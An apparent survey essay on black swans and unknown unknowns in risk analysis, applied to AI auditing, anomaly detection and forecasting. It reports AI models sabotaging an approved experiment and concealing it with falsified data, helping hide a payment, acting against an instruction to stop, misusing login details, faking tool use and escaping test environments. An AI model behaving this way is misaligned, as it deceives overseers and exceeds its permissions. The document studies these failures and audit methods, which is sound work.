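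Steele and Stefánsson object that the rule fails when a new possibility changes how the old evidence should be interpreted. In one example, you see your partner entering your best friend's house after claiming to be working late, and conclude that the two are having an affair. Then someone suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for you. An affair should now seem less likely relative to an innocent friendship, but the rule keeps the ratio of their probabilities fixed. Similarly, a developer who trusts a model because of a high test score should trust it less after realising that the answers might have been in its training data.

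Steele and Stefánsson discuss an example of this problem from the philosopher Anna Mahtani. You are about to see a fair coin tossed, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You then learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. If you give a 10% chance to the coin landing with Stonehenge up, the rule keeps heads and lion equally likely, at 45% each. But the coin is still fair, so heads should stay at 50% and only the lion should drop, to 40%.

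Defenders of the rule could reply that the discovery changes the meaning of the old possibilities, or that the list first grows according to the rule and ordinary learning changes the ratios in a second step. Steele and Stefánsson call both replies ad hoc. They think the ratio should stay the same only when the new possibility is irrelevant to comparing A and B, and they doubt that any general rule covers the other cases.

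When a new kind of failure is discovered, it may not be enough to add a row to a table of risks and scale down the others. For example, a developer who learns that a model has been faking web searches has reason to doubt its other claims about using tools.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An anomaly detector, or out-of-distribution detector, learns what normal inputs look like, scores each new input by how much it differs from them, and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. It therefore works without a list of what might go wrong. In their 2021 agenda, Hendrycks and colleagues recommended using such detectors to warn operators, trigger a fail-safe mode and catch new forms of misuse.

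They also warned that too many false alarms would lead operators to ignore the detector. Suppose 100 of a million daily inputs are truly anomalous, and a detector catches 95% of them while raising false alarms on 1% of normal inputs. It would raise about 10,000 false alarms and 95 real ones, so over 99% of its alarms would be false. Detectors in 2021 also had trouble with anomalies unlike any they had seen. Detectors for large image collections could not reliably flag even random noise.

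An anomaly detector can find a kind of input that nobody had listed, but people still have to work out what it is and whether it is dangerous. It can also miss new failures on familiar inputs, such as calculator hacking, which could begin with an ordinary question.

### Paying people to find confident mistakes

Many machine learning papers use "unknown unknown" in a different sense, to mean an input for which a model makes a wrong prediction with high confidence. These errors reflect gaps in what the model has learned, and a person might easily have foreseen them.

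*Beat the Machine*, a 2011 paper by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, describes an early search for such mistakes in two programs that kept advertisements off web pages with hate speech or adult content. Less than 0.1% of pages contain hate speech, so if a program correctly classifies 95% of each type of page, inspectors have to check about 20,000 random pages to find one hateful page that it missed.

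Attenberg and colleagues paid online workers to find web pages that would fool programs designed to flag offensive content. A worker earned up to 50 cents for each mistake, with higher pay when the program had been more confident. The first version paid the same for every mistake, and workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the program had wrongly flagged, because these were easier to find. The researchers then set a separate task for finding offensive pages that passed as harmless.

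In the final version, 27% of the pages workers submitted for hate speech exposed a mistake, compared with 9% of pages in a random sample spread evenly across confidence levels. For adult content, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. These percentages measure the efficiency of the search, not how often the programs failed in use. In a quarter of the mistakes workers found, the program had been 100% confident that the page was harmless.

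The mistakes the workers found also formed patterns. A new program trained on some of them classified others accurately, but did poorly on mistakes from the random sample. So the workers had found whole types of input that the original programs handled badly and random checks had mostly missed.

The designers had named the failure they were looking for, an offensive page that passes as harmless. Workers could still refine the list by submitting obscure kinds of hate speech, which Attenberg and colleagues note can target even dwarves or data miners. The workers had no reason to report any other type of failure, because the scheme would not have paid them for it.

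Google later ran a similar contest for image classifiers. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* reports that participants had an incentive to find images that the models misclassified, and that these images revealed failure modes.

### Searching for confident mistakes by algorithm

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes a two-stage method that automatically chooses which cases to check for a classifier's confident mistakes. In the paper's main example, a classifier has learned from pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats, so it confidently labels a white dog as a cat.

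1. Sort the confident predictions into groups with similar features and similar confidence.
2. Repeatedly pick a group, draw a case from it and ask a person for the correct label. Choose the group with the highest value of

average payoff so far + bonus for groups checked less often

The reward is higher when a check reveals a mistake. The bonus keeps the search from settling too early on the first group that contains one. Researchers call this method a bandit algorithm, after the problem of choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts.

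Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, allowing it to check a fifth of the confident predictions. On the cat and dog pictures, it found mistakes more efficiently than checking random images or the images the classifier was least sure about. It also did better than checking the images least like the training data, which is roughly what an anomaly detector would select.

The method relies on mistakes forming clusters that the available features can describe. Otherwise, the authors acknowledge, it would do no better than a blind search. They also created most of the gaps themselves. In three datasets they removed certain groups from the training data, and in the fourth they trained on reviews of electronics and tested on reviews of books. So the experiments show that the algorithm can find a gap without being told where it is, but not that it can find a kind of failure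 its designers could not name, since it can only find wrong labels.

### Automated audits of language models

A language model can fail in many ways besides choosing the wrong label. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool that uses one AI model to audit another. Researchers write a short "seed" instruction describing what to investigate. The auditor model then invents a situation and simulates the users and tools while the target model responds. A third model scores the transcripts for problems such as deception, and people read the most worrying transcripts.

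Anthropic's first trial ran 111 seed scenarios on 14 models. Some models tried to report their fictional employers for wrongdoing even when the act was harmless, such as dumping clean water in the ocean or putting sugar in candy. This was surprising, but Anthropic had already described models reporting wrongdoing, so the finding refined the list of known behaviours without adding to it. Anthropic acknowledged that 111 scenarios were too few to explore many unusual cases.

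*ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on another auditing method, describes Petri as a way to test "researcher-specified misalignment hypotheses". A few seeds are more open. *Introduction to automated AI security auditing framework petri* quotes one that includes an instruction to probe for "unexpected behaviors", although the seed then specifies which trick to try. Even with an open seed, a new kind of failure might get low scores if it does not match any of the problems the scoring model looks for.

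People who read the transcripts can notice such failures. For *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) thought of situations where an AI agent might do harm, ran them in Petri and read the results. In one situation, an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment that its managers have approved. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and concealed it in 11 of them, in one case by replacing key data with zeros and reporting a normal run. Of the other 11 models, only Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly, in one of 20 runs.

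Sabotage was already a known concern, so the results mainly added information about how models do it and which ones do. In another scenario, a founder was misleading investors, and GPT-5.5 failed in opposite ways. It helped hide a suspicious payment in one run, and in another it warned the investors after the founder had told it to stop taking action. Lynch and colleagues caution against ranking models by these results, because they had adjusted the scenarios to provoke particular models.

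Real use can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (Slocum, Palan and colleagues, 2026) found that standard tests did not measure most of the behaviours behind a security incident in July 2026. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) notes that developers discovered some surprising behaviours of coding agents by monitoring their own internal use of the agents.

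Lim and Neo turned three such behaviours into tests, including misusing a colleague's login details and treating a question as an order. Their auditor takes the beginning of a real coding session and steers the rest towards the chosen behaviour. In 900 audits of three models, each model was the worst on a different behaviour. Monitoring had expanded the list of known behaviours, and the audits measured behaviours already on that list.

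Two methods that Anthropic announced in 2026 depend less on a detailed list. One searches for categories of question that lead a model to act out of character. This can reveal unexpected triggers, but researchers still have to define "out of character". The other trains a model to describe behaviours it picked up during fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts an already trained model. In principle, the model could describe a behaviour nobody had thought of, but only if it came from fine-tuning.

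Nobody can calculate what share of a model's unlisted failures an audit has found, because nobody knows the total. *AuditBench* (2026) avoids this problem by planting hidden behaviours in 56 models and measuring how often an AI investigator uncovers them. The investigator did best with tools that used other models to write varied prompts, but some tools that worked well on their own did not help it.

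Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from demonstrations, and further training to resist discovery made auditing harder still. The success rate on planted behaviours is therefore a poor guide to how many accidental behaviours an audit would find.

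## What counts as a black swan

Some writers use "black swan" to mean an unknown unknown, others a rare input that testers happened not to sample, and others a disaster that experts had warned about for years. The right response depends on which kind of event it is, because more testing may find a rare input but will not make managers listen to a warning.

### Taleb's three attributes

Taleb's black swan is an outlier, has an extreme impact and looks explainable only in hindsight. In *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to his 2007 book, Taleb calls an event an outlier if nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility. The impact can be good, and Taleb thinks almost every important discovery was a black swan. It also counts as a black swan when a strongly expected event doesn't happen.

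Taleb's best-known example is a turkey that a butcher feeds every day for a thousand days. The turkey's evidence that the butcher is kind is strongest just before he kills it. By the rule of three, a thousand safe days would put the daily risk below 0.3% with 95% confidence. But that rule assumes the risk is the same and independent each day, and the butcher plans to kill the turkey for Thanksgiving.

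In Taleb's example, a turkey's slaughter is a black swan for the turkey but a white swan for the butcher, who expects it. Likewise, the attacks of 11 September 2001 were a black swan for the victims but not for the people who planned them. Taleb considers looking for an "objective" black swan, one that would be the same for every observer, the most severe misreading of his book.

Taleb also argues that the attacks could happen only because so few people had thought of them. If the danger had seemed realistic the day before, airliners would have had locked, bulletproof cockpit doors. A history of black swans therefore leaves out those that someone foresaw and prevented.

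*An ontological investigation of unimaginable events* (2018) makes the first attribute stricter by counting only events that the observer cannot imagine, which excludes any event that the observer imagined but dismissed as far too unlikely. The paper also drops the third attribute, hindsight, as inessential.

### Grey swans and dragon-kings

The glossary of Taleb's book has a separate entry for "Mandelbrotian Gray Swans", named after the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot. These are extreme events that people can partly allow for but cannot calculate precisely, such as earthquakes, bestselling books and stock market crashes. Taleb later described grey swans as rare, consequential deviations that are consistent with the statistics.

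Whether an event is a grey swan or a black swan can depend on the model. Suppose losses follow the Pareto distribution with α = 1.5 used earlier to compare tails. An analyst who uses this distribution will expect an occasional loss of more than 100 times the mean, so such a loss is a grey swan. It is a black swan for an analyst who assumes an exponential distribution with the same mean, because it is practically impossible under that model.

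A black swan results from incomplete knowledge. Heavy tails make black swans worse, but Taleb insists that the idea is not about heavy tails.

The physicist Didier Sornette, who worked on the data breach studies described earlier, introduced the term "dragon-king" for an event too large to fit the distribution of the others because a different mechanism helped produce it. For example, the sizes of French cities roughly follow a power law, but Paris is much too large to fit it. Sornette thinks some dragon-kings are predictable, since the special mechanism may leave signs beforehand.

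An event can be both a dragon-king, which stands out from the data, and a black swan, which stands out from what somebody believed. Glette-Iversen and Aven (2021) wrote in *On the meaning of and relationship between dragon-kings, black swans and related concepts* that the relationship between these terms was still unclear despite considerable research.

Some researchers have tried to define black swans by size alone. *Quantifying the Unexpected* (2022) counts an event as a black swan if it exceeds both the largest event on record and the upper limit estimated from that record. By this test, the First World War and the 2001 attacks were black swans, and the stock market crash of 1987 was a grey one. The number of goals scored by the footballer Lionel Messi is also a black swan by this test, although its impact was hardly extreme in Taleb's sense.

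*From subexponential distributions to black swan dominance* (2022) instead counts an event as a black swan only if it dominates all the others in its context. A 30-day delay qualifies when compared with one day, but not with 300 days. Neither test depends on who was surprised, and Taleb thinks leaving out the observer defeats the purpose.

### The dispute in risk research

*Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment and management* (Aven, 2015) defines a black swan as an extreme event that is surprising relative to someone's knowledge and beliefs. The definition includes three types of event because each calls for different measures. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Black Swans* (2017), to which Aven was a key contributor, gives examples.

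- **Unknown unknowns** are events that nobody anywhere knows about, such as a new type of virus.
- **Unknown knowns** are events that other people know about but the assessors have left out. A man drinks from a water container he uses every day, and this time the liquid is poisonous. He had never considered this, although plenty of people know that it can happen.
- **Dismissed events** are ones the assessors listed but judged too improbable to matter. Analysts consider a poisonous liquid and rule it out with a physical argument, but the real conditions differ from those they assumed.

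The association also counts surprising combinations of familiar failures as black swans. Every oil company knew before the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010 that a well could blow out, but this disaster combined several failures. People misjudged pressure tests and missed signs in the data that fluid was entering the well. Equipment then failed to divert the gas, and the shears meant to seal the well did not work.

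Surprise also depends on how much of the industry one considers. If each of 200 oil installations has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major accident each year, the chance of at least one accident among them in ten years is 86%. A regulator should therefore expect one, though the staff of the installation where it happens may still be surprised.

In *Perspectives on risk and the unforeseen*, Haugen and Vinnem (2015) proposed reserving the term "black swan" for unknown unknowns. They thought the wider definition could mislead people and would be counterproductive in managing risk. The danger is clearest when a company lists a hazard, dismisses it and then has the accident, because the company could call the accident a black swan, as though nobody could have known.

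Paté-Cornell (2012), in *On "Black Swans" and "Perfect Storms"*, complained that industry and government used both phrases as excuses to wait for an accident before acting. According to an editorial from AIChE, the American chemical engineers' institute, such an accident can start when engineers reviewing a plant think of a new hazard but dismiss it as "not credible" because they cannot name a company that has experienced it.

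In *Dragons, black swans and decisions*, Ale, Hartford and Slater (2020) also regarded unknown unknowns as the real black swans, and called the growing literature on other varieties "cygnology". They thought many supposed surprises came from confusing the improbable with the impossible. For instance, if one flight in 5 million crashes, a passenger can reasonably ignore the risk, but with 37 million flights a year there will be about seven crashes.

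The narrow definition is hard to apply because it requires showing that nobody knew. Ale and colleagues' own example is London's Millennium Bridge, which closed soon after it opened in 2000 because walkers had unconsciously fallen into step with its sideways swaying and made it worse. Japanese engineers had described this effect on another footbridge in 1993, so it was an unknown known, although Ale and colleagues say it was discovered only after the closure.

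Aven's definition is easier to check, because an assessor's own documents may show what they had listed and dismissed. It also allows investigators to record that an accident surprised a company and still blame the company if it ought to have expected the accident.

Paté-Cornell distinguished black swans, which involve epistemic uncertainty (a lack of knowledge), from perfect storms, which involve aleatory uncertainty (chance, as in the roll of a die). In AIChE's summary, a black swan is impossible to imagine because we have known nothing like it, while a perfect storm occurs when several forces combine to cause a disaster greater than the sum of their separate effects.

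The original perfect storm, the subject of a 2000 film, formed when a storm from the United States met a cold front and the remains of a tropical storm. Each of these was ordinary, but the combination was very rare. According to the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association, experts can calculate the probability of such storms quite precisely, and engineers design offshore platforms to withstand the waves they cause.

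The two approaches conflict over Deepwater Horizon. Several known failures combined, which fits AIChE's description of a perfect storm, but AIChE calls it a black swan. It keeps the terms apart because reliable statistics exist for perfect storms but usually not for dismissed events. Many failures of AI systems would likewise have familiar parts but no reliable probability for the combination.

### Definitions in machine learning

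Machine learning researchers have added their own definitions. *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) gives the most mathematical one and argues that black swans can occur in an unchanging world if people misperceive it.

| Work | What counts as a black swan | Must somebody be mistaken? |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Not defined. The discussion covers rare events of great impact, such as the Flash Crash and COVID-19 | Not stated, though some of the events are "outside prior experience" |
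| *Safety Cases* | A rare but catastrophic failure | No |
| Lee and colleagues | A state and action that people believe impossible and whose reward they greatly overestimate | Yes, about both probability and reward |
| *Position* | A large gap between the results of the policy that looks best and those of the policy that is best | Yes, about which policy is best |

*Safety Cases* also gives a second version, in which the black swan is the rare input that causes the catastrophic misbehaviour. Neither version requires anyone to be surprised. One of the paper's examples is a brake cable that snaps too rarely to do so in testing, although some cable will snap once enough cars are on the road. A manufacturer could know the failure rate exactly, in which case neither Taleb nor Aven would call the failure a black swan.

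Lee and colleagues use a Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated decisions. At each step, the decision maker is in some state and takes an action. The action brings a reward, which is negative if it does harm, and leads to another state with some probability. Lee and colleagues compare a true process with the process people perceive. A third process contains the estimates people make from their perceived experience.

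Two functions turn the true process into the perceived one. One distorts rewards, so that small losses seem worse than they are but very large ones seem less bad. The other distorts probabilities, and can reduce the probability of a rare loss to zero. A combination of state and action is a black swan if it meets two conditions:

true reward − perceived reward < −C

0 < true probability < ε, but perceived probability = 0

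Here C is a large number and ε a small one, and whoever applies the definition has to choose them.

Suppose a company gives an AI agent full access to its files. Each week there is a 0.1% chance that the agent will get an ambiguous instruction and delete the client records, which would cost $1 million. The managers believe this is impossible, and would guess the cost at $100,000 if asked. With C = $500,000 and ε = 1%, the deletion is a black swan, because the true reward is $900,000 lower than the perceived one. It would not be a black swan if the managers gave it even a one-in-a-million chance.

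Lee and colleagues assume that all rewards lie between a fixed minimum and maximum, so their definition does not require heavy-tailed harm. In the example, no deletion can cost more than $1 million. So black swans in their sense could exist even if premise 2 of the argument, that harm from AI is heavy-tailed, were false.

They also proved that, in their model, people choose the best action despite misperception if they make only one decision or there are only two states. But with three states and two steps, people can choose wrongly even if they perceive every reward correctly. More experience does not necessarily help, because their estimates approach the perceived process rather than the true one.

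Their main real-world example is Lehman Brothers. They attribute the bank's 2008 bankruptcy to a change in investors' perception over 72 hours. Ale and colleagues consider the wider financial crisis entirely predictable, because banks had lent to people who could not repay. The two views are compatible if the investors were among those who failed to see the crisis coming.

The definition is oddly narrow because it requires both mistakes at once. If the managers knew that losing the records would cost $1 million but thought it could never happen, the loss would not count. Similarly, many people before the September 11 attacks would have recognised how terrible such attacks would be, even if they thought them impossible.

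The psychology is also doubtful. Lee and colleagues note that most people would pay 15 to insure against a 1% chance of losing 1,000, although the expected loss is only 10. They give a rare loss too much weight. People with the distortions that Lee and colleagues go on to define would normally refuse the insurance. The definition therefore describes a mistake that people can make but generally don't.

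*Position*, by Jin and Lee, builds on the same true and perceived processes but defines a black swan by a "robustness gap":

gap = true value of the best policy − true value of the policy that looks best

In the example, suppose full access saves the company $10,000 a week and limited access, which carries no risk of deletion, saves $5,000. After subtracting the expected loss of $1,000, full access is worth $9,000 a week. Full access both looks best and is best, so the gap is zero. By this definition, no black swan occurs even in the week when the agent deletes the records, although the deletion is a black swan by Lee and colleagues' definition.

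The gap can also be large without a rare event, for example if a company chooses a product that performs far worse than its rival every week. A footnote in *Position* is closer to ordinary usage, describing black swans as catastrophic events outside a system's current model to which the system assigns almost no probability *or* too little harm. Because either error is enough, the 2001 attacks would qualify. But the paper's claim that black swans are inevitable relies on the gap, not on the footnote's definition.

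### The Flash Crash

Regulators and exchanges had foreseen sudden market collapses for more than 20 years before the Flash Crash of May 2010. After the crash of 1987, American exchanges introduced rules to halt trading during steep falls. The futures exchange CME also had an automatic pause to interrupt cascades of selling. During the Flash Crash, it stopped trading in stock-index futures for five seconds, and their price then began to recover.

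The Flash Crash was therefore not an unknown unknown, and Haugen and Vinnem's definition excludes it, though people may not have expected one large selling program to run in a volatile market with so few buyers. It could be a black swan in Aven's sense for investors who had thought such a fall practically impossible. It also resembles a perfect storm because it combined familiar forces, but without the reliable statistics that engineers have for waves.

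The machine learning definitions are harder to apply. *Safety Cases* requires a failure, and it is debatable whether the program failed, since it sold at the pace its users had set. Applying Lee and colleagues' definition would require evidence of what traders believed about both the probability and the cost. *Quantifying the Unexpected* rules out black swans in the daily movements of the Dow Jones index. It finds the record too short to set an upper limit, so even the largest movement would be a grey swan.

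### COVID-19

Lee and colleagues list COVID-19 among black swans, but *The black swan paradox* recounts that Taleb rejected the label and called the pandemic "wholly predictable". The article notes the irony that a claim that an event was predictable can itself be an example of hindsight, Taleb's third attribute.

Records from before the pandemic support Taleb on this point. In 2018, the World Health Organization added "Disease X", a hypothetical epidemic from an unknown pathogen, to its list of research priorities. In October 2019, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and its partners rehearsed a pandemic caused by a new coronavirus. *Swans Rhinos and Elephants Are Animating Risk Debates*, published by GARP, an association of risk managers, includes COVID-19 among disasters that followed largely unheeded warnings.

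Still, nobody had listed this particular virus, and the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association had used a new type of virus as its example of an unknown unknown. So the answer depends on whether one describes the event as a pandemic from this virus or as "a pandemic from a new virus", which was on official lists. *The black swan paradox* notes that the event could also mean either the outbreak or its effects on the world. Someone could have expected a pandemic without expecting governments to close schools in most countries.

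Taleb's position is less clear-cut than the denial suggests. The 2007 prologue lists epidemics and the crash of 1987 among the things that follow "Black Swan dynamics", but the same book's glossary classes stock market crashes as grey swans. The definition depends on the observer, which can account for some of this inconsistency. COVID-19 could be a grey swan for an epidemiologist and a black swan for a restaurant owner who had never thought about pandemics.

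### AI agents that left their test environments

In 2026, AI companies disclosed that during tests, some of their agents had left the environments meant to contain them and reached other systems. Researchers had foreseen this kind of event long before. *Safety Cases* (March 2024) cites 2012 work on "boxing", or confining, AI systems. It describes a safety argument that relies on isolating a system so that it can affect the world only through a few closely watched channels. It also suggests that developers show that a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, would not leave the company's server.

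These escapes were therefore not unknown unknowns in general, and Haugen and Vinnem's definition excludes them, though the exact steps an agent takes may still be new.

Whether an escape counts as a black swan under Aven's definition depends on what the people running the test believed. It was a dismissed event if they had judged it practically impossible, but not a surprise if they knew the barriers were weak and accepted the risk. A barrier shows that somebody had considered an escape, but not how likely they thought it was.

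Severity matters too. *Safety Cases* reserves "catastrophe" for large-scale devastation, such as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, and an agent can break into another computer without causing nearly that much harm. The owners of the systems the agents reached may not have known about the tests. If the escape had done enough harm, it could have been a black swan for them in Taleb's sense, even though AI researchers had discussed the possibility for more than a decade.

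## Whether "black swan" names something measurable

Lee and colleagues define a black swan with two inequalities, which implies that anyone with the right data could count them. Taleb uses the term to warn people against trusting that kind of calculation. If black swans are measurable, a company can track its exposure to them and a regulator can check the figures. Otherwise, the term may still be a useful warning, but people need another way to tell good warnings from bad ones.

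### Four candidate quantities

Black swans may be measurable because surprise depends only on what somebody expected and what happened, and both can leave a record. *Black Swans*, a reference page on the forum site GreaterWrong, adds that people can give a black swan a probability because their decisions already imply one. Suppose a company refuses to pay $1,000 for a backup that would certainly prevent a $10 million loss. If it cares only about expected cost, it is acting as though the chance of that loss were below 1 in 10,000. An auditor could work this out even if nobody at the company had written down a probability.

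The inference fails if the managers never thought of the loss. In that case they made no decision about it, so the missing backup is evidence of an oversight rather than a belief.

The table gives four quantities that somebody might measure.

| Quantity | Who would measure what | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tail index of harm | Insurers record the cost of each failure, and statisticians estimate how fast the probability falls as the cost rises | Surprise, since anyone who knows the tail index expects an occasional enormous loss |
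| Unseen share of inputs | Testers count the kinds of input that appear only once | Harm, and inputs outside the distribution they sampled |
| Gap between believed and true probabilities | Researchers ask people for their beliefs and compare these with how often the event happens | Harm, unless they also ask about costs |
| Surprise against earlier forecasts | A forecasting organisation records probabilities, then scores them when it knows the outcome | Harm, and events that no question covered |

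The tail index and the unseen share do not depend on anyone's beliefs, so they are the same for the turkey and the butcher. The gap between believed and true probability can differ between the two, but measuring it requires the true probability, which nobody has for the rarest events. Suppose managers put the chance of an accident at one in a million per year when it is one in a thousand. A century of records would have a 90% chance of containing no accident, in which case the mistake would go unnoticed.

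### Scoring surprise

Recorded forecasts avoid this problem because scoring them requires only the outcome. If a forecaster gave probability p to what then happened,

surprise = −log₂(p)

The unit is the bit. A coin landing heads is worth 1 bit, and each halving of the probability adds another.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Some were subject experts, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The table shows the probability each group gave to four results that AI systems later achieved. The first three are scores on standard tests, and the last is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

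| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% (3.4 bits) | 21.4% (2.2 bits) |
| MMLU (questions on many subjects) | 7.2% (3.8 bits) | 25% (2.0 bits) |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% (2.3 bits) | 43.5% (1.2 bits) |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% (5.4 bits) | 8.6% (3.5 bits) |

The olympiad result surprised the superforecasters slightly more than a coin landing heads five times in a row. Their scores for the four results add up to 15 bits, the same as for a single event with a 1 in 32,000 chance. But adding the scores is valid only if the superforecasters thought the results were independent, and unexpectedly fast progress in AI would make all four more likely.

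One large surprise does not prove that the forecasts were bad. The tournament has settled 38 questions so far. If each had concerned an independent event with a true probability of 2.3%, the chance of at least one happening would have been 59%. The olympiad result harmed no one, so a high surprise score is not enough to identify a disaster.

Scores also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis (Kai Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that a week earlier forecasters still expected the proof in 2035.

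Forecasters may give a fair chance to a proof well before their median date, so an early proof may be less of a miss than that date suggests. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had a median answer of December 2035, but its 17 forecasters gave a 26.5% chance to a date before 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives further estimates from a panel and from one of its superforecasters, Dan Mayland.

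| Forecast | Probability | Surprise if it comes true |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: an AI working independently solves one and a journal publishes the proof before 2030 | 26.5% | 1.9 bits |
| Median expert on the panel: AI solves one, or substantially helps to, by 2030 | 20.4% | 2.3 bits |
| Mayland, same question, by 2030 | 40% | 1.3 bits |
| Mayland, same question, by 2027 | 2% | 5.6 bits |

Mayland's 2% was mostly a judgement about administrative procedure. The panel's question counts a problem as solved only when the institute that awards the prizes accepts the solution, at least two years after publication. The Metaculus question requires an AI to work independently, whereas Alpöge worked with Claude. So none of these forecasts gives a probability that a proof would exist by November 2026, which is what surprised people.

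An event that nobody listed has no forecast. If we treat its probability as zero, the surprise is infinite, so every unlisted event gets the same score. The economist G. L. S. Shackle proposed grading each possibility by how much it would surprise a person, without requiring the grades to add up to anything. Adding a possibility to the list then doesn't require regrading the others. *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone* argues that risk analysts have neglected this work. Shackle's method suits an incomplete list better than probability does, but people still cannot grade a possibility they have not thought of.

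The best available measure would probably combine surprise with harm. An event would count as a black swan for a group if its surprise to that group, measured in bits, and the damage it caused both exceeded chosen thresholds. *The black swan paradox* suggests dropping the thresholds and placing events on a continuum of perceived unpredictability and impact. Either version could apply to events that somebody had forecast, but not to unknown unknowns.

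### The case that the term is a warning

A company can't list its own unknown unknowns, because any it wrote down would no longer be an unknown unknown. A footnote in *Position* similarly says that many black swans become merely rare events once people partly understand them. The FAIR Institute's *Black Swans in Risk* calls using Taleb's term in a risk programme an oxymoron.

This objection is weaker when an outsider does the measuring. The butcher could measure how wrong the turkey is without telling it. Listing an event also does not always prevent surprise. The superforecasters had considered an olympiad gold medal and given it a 2.3% chance.

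People often use the term "black swan" to get attention. According to the FAIR Institute, risk managers use it to flag extreme events, to keep executives from ignoring a ruinous loss just because its average annual cost is low. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association also describes the black swan as a metaphor for focusing attention on serious events that may occur.

People usually call a particular event a black swan only after it happens. Applying the label earlier is awkward, because anyone who names the event has already listed it as a possibility. The forum post *AGI as a Black Swan Event* suggests that the creation of artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) could be a black swan. But the 2022 tournament had already included a question about it, and the experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm its existence by 2030. The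 post's claim makes more sense as a prediction that AGI will surprise most people.

Russell Thomas argues in *Splattered Swan* (2020) that no event is a black swan in itself. He attributes surprise to a process that includes whatever generates the events, the evidence people have about it and the way they reason. For example, bomber crews in the Second World War sometimes hit their own side. Planners who assumed perfect aim would never have considered this, but an analyst could have pointed out the faulty assumption beforehand. An analyst can therefore give a specific warning about a process without identifying the disaster it might lead to.

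Most warnings about black swans are vaguer than that. "Expect the unexpected" fits any outcome, because a disaster would confirm it and the lack of one so far wouldn't refute it.

### The label as an excuse

Paté-Cornell considers true black swans extremely rare and the AIDS virus one of very few examples, according to *How 'black swans' and 'perfect storms' become lame excuses* (2012), Stanford University's account of her research. She complained that people use the label as an excuse for waiting. Most new hazards give signs that people can monitor, and perfect storms combine events that have all happened before.

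The designers of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant ignored earthquakes in 869 and 1611 that had produced waves similar to those of March 2011. Two such waves in about 1,140 years is an average of one every 570 years, which implies roughly a 7% chance of one during 40 years of operation. An estimate from two events is crude, but a 7% chance is high enough to consider.

According to Project Syndicate's *Black Swans of August*, managers of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998, and of most major banks in 2008, made the same excuse, suggesting that nobody could have expected them to allow for a financial collapse. The excuse was weaker in 2008 because the bankers could have learned from 1998.

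Other risk researchers agree with Paté-Cornell. Krausmann and Necci argue in *Thinking the unthinkable* that technological accidents are generally foreseeable and that companies can prevent them by managing risk responsibly. In *Risk science applied to major risk events in history*, Thekdi and Aven (2023) studied past disasters of the kind that people often call black swans or unforeseeable, and wrote that many could, with hindsight, have been foreseen.

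The qualification about hindsight matters because Taleb's third attribute is that black swans look explainable afterwards. A fair test would also count the warnings that came to nothing. If engineers raise 1,000 concerns and one comes true, investigators will find a memo that predicted the accident, but the managers may have had no way to tell which memo mattered. Thekdi and Aven also propose a way to classify the quality of the evidence in risk studies, which would avoid the problem of hindsight if assessors applied it before an accident.

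### Whether black swans are inevitable

*Position* argues that black swans are inevitable in complex AI systems. Its main support is a theorem that, in any environment with at least three states and two steps, one can construct false beliefs about probabilities and rewards that make a disastrous policy look best.

This would show that harmful misperceptions are possible, but not that anybody has them. Similarly, for any sufficiently complicated road network, someone could draw a map that sends drivers into a lake, but that does not mean the maps in drivers' cars do so.

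The theorem is also false as stated. If every action brings the same reward, all policies are equally good, and no false belief can lead to a bad choice. Jin and Lee adapted the theorem from Lee and colleagues, who had proved only that *some* environment with three states and two steps has this kind of problem, and that the best policy there can change. Lee and colleagues allow for a "safe" perception that leaves no black swans. Jin and Lee do require the environment to allow severe, improbable outcomes, which excludes the case of equal rewards but doesn't address the difference between possible and actual mistakes.

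A further result in *Position* gives a minimum for the robustness gap between the best policy and the one that looks best:

gap ≥ overestimate of the policy that looks best − (its apparent advantage + error in judging the best policy)

In the earlier example, a company can give an AI agent full access to its files, apparently worth $10,000 a week, or limited access, worth $5,000. Suppose the managers judge limited access correctly but ignore a 1% weekly chance that full access will lead to a deletion costing $1 million. They then overestimate the value of full access by $10,000 a week. Its apparent advantage is $5,000, so the gap is at least $5,000 a week. If the chance were 0.1%, as in the original example, the overestimate would be only $1,000 and the formula would not imply any gap.

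The formula is correct, but it assumes a large overestimate. Jin and Lee justify this assumption with the theorem, which at most shows that such an overestimate could occur.

They also argue that once-in-a-decade catastrophes are almost guaranteed over long periods. With a 10% chance each year, the probability of at least one is 65% over ten years and 99.5% over fifty. This assumes that the hazard exists and that nobody reduces it. An event this likely would also not surprise people who knew the rate.

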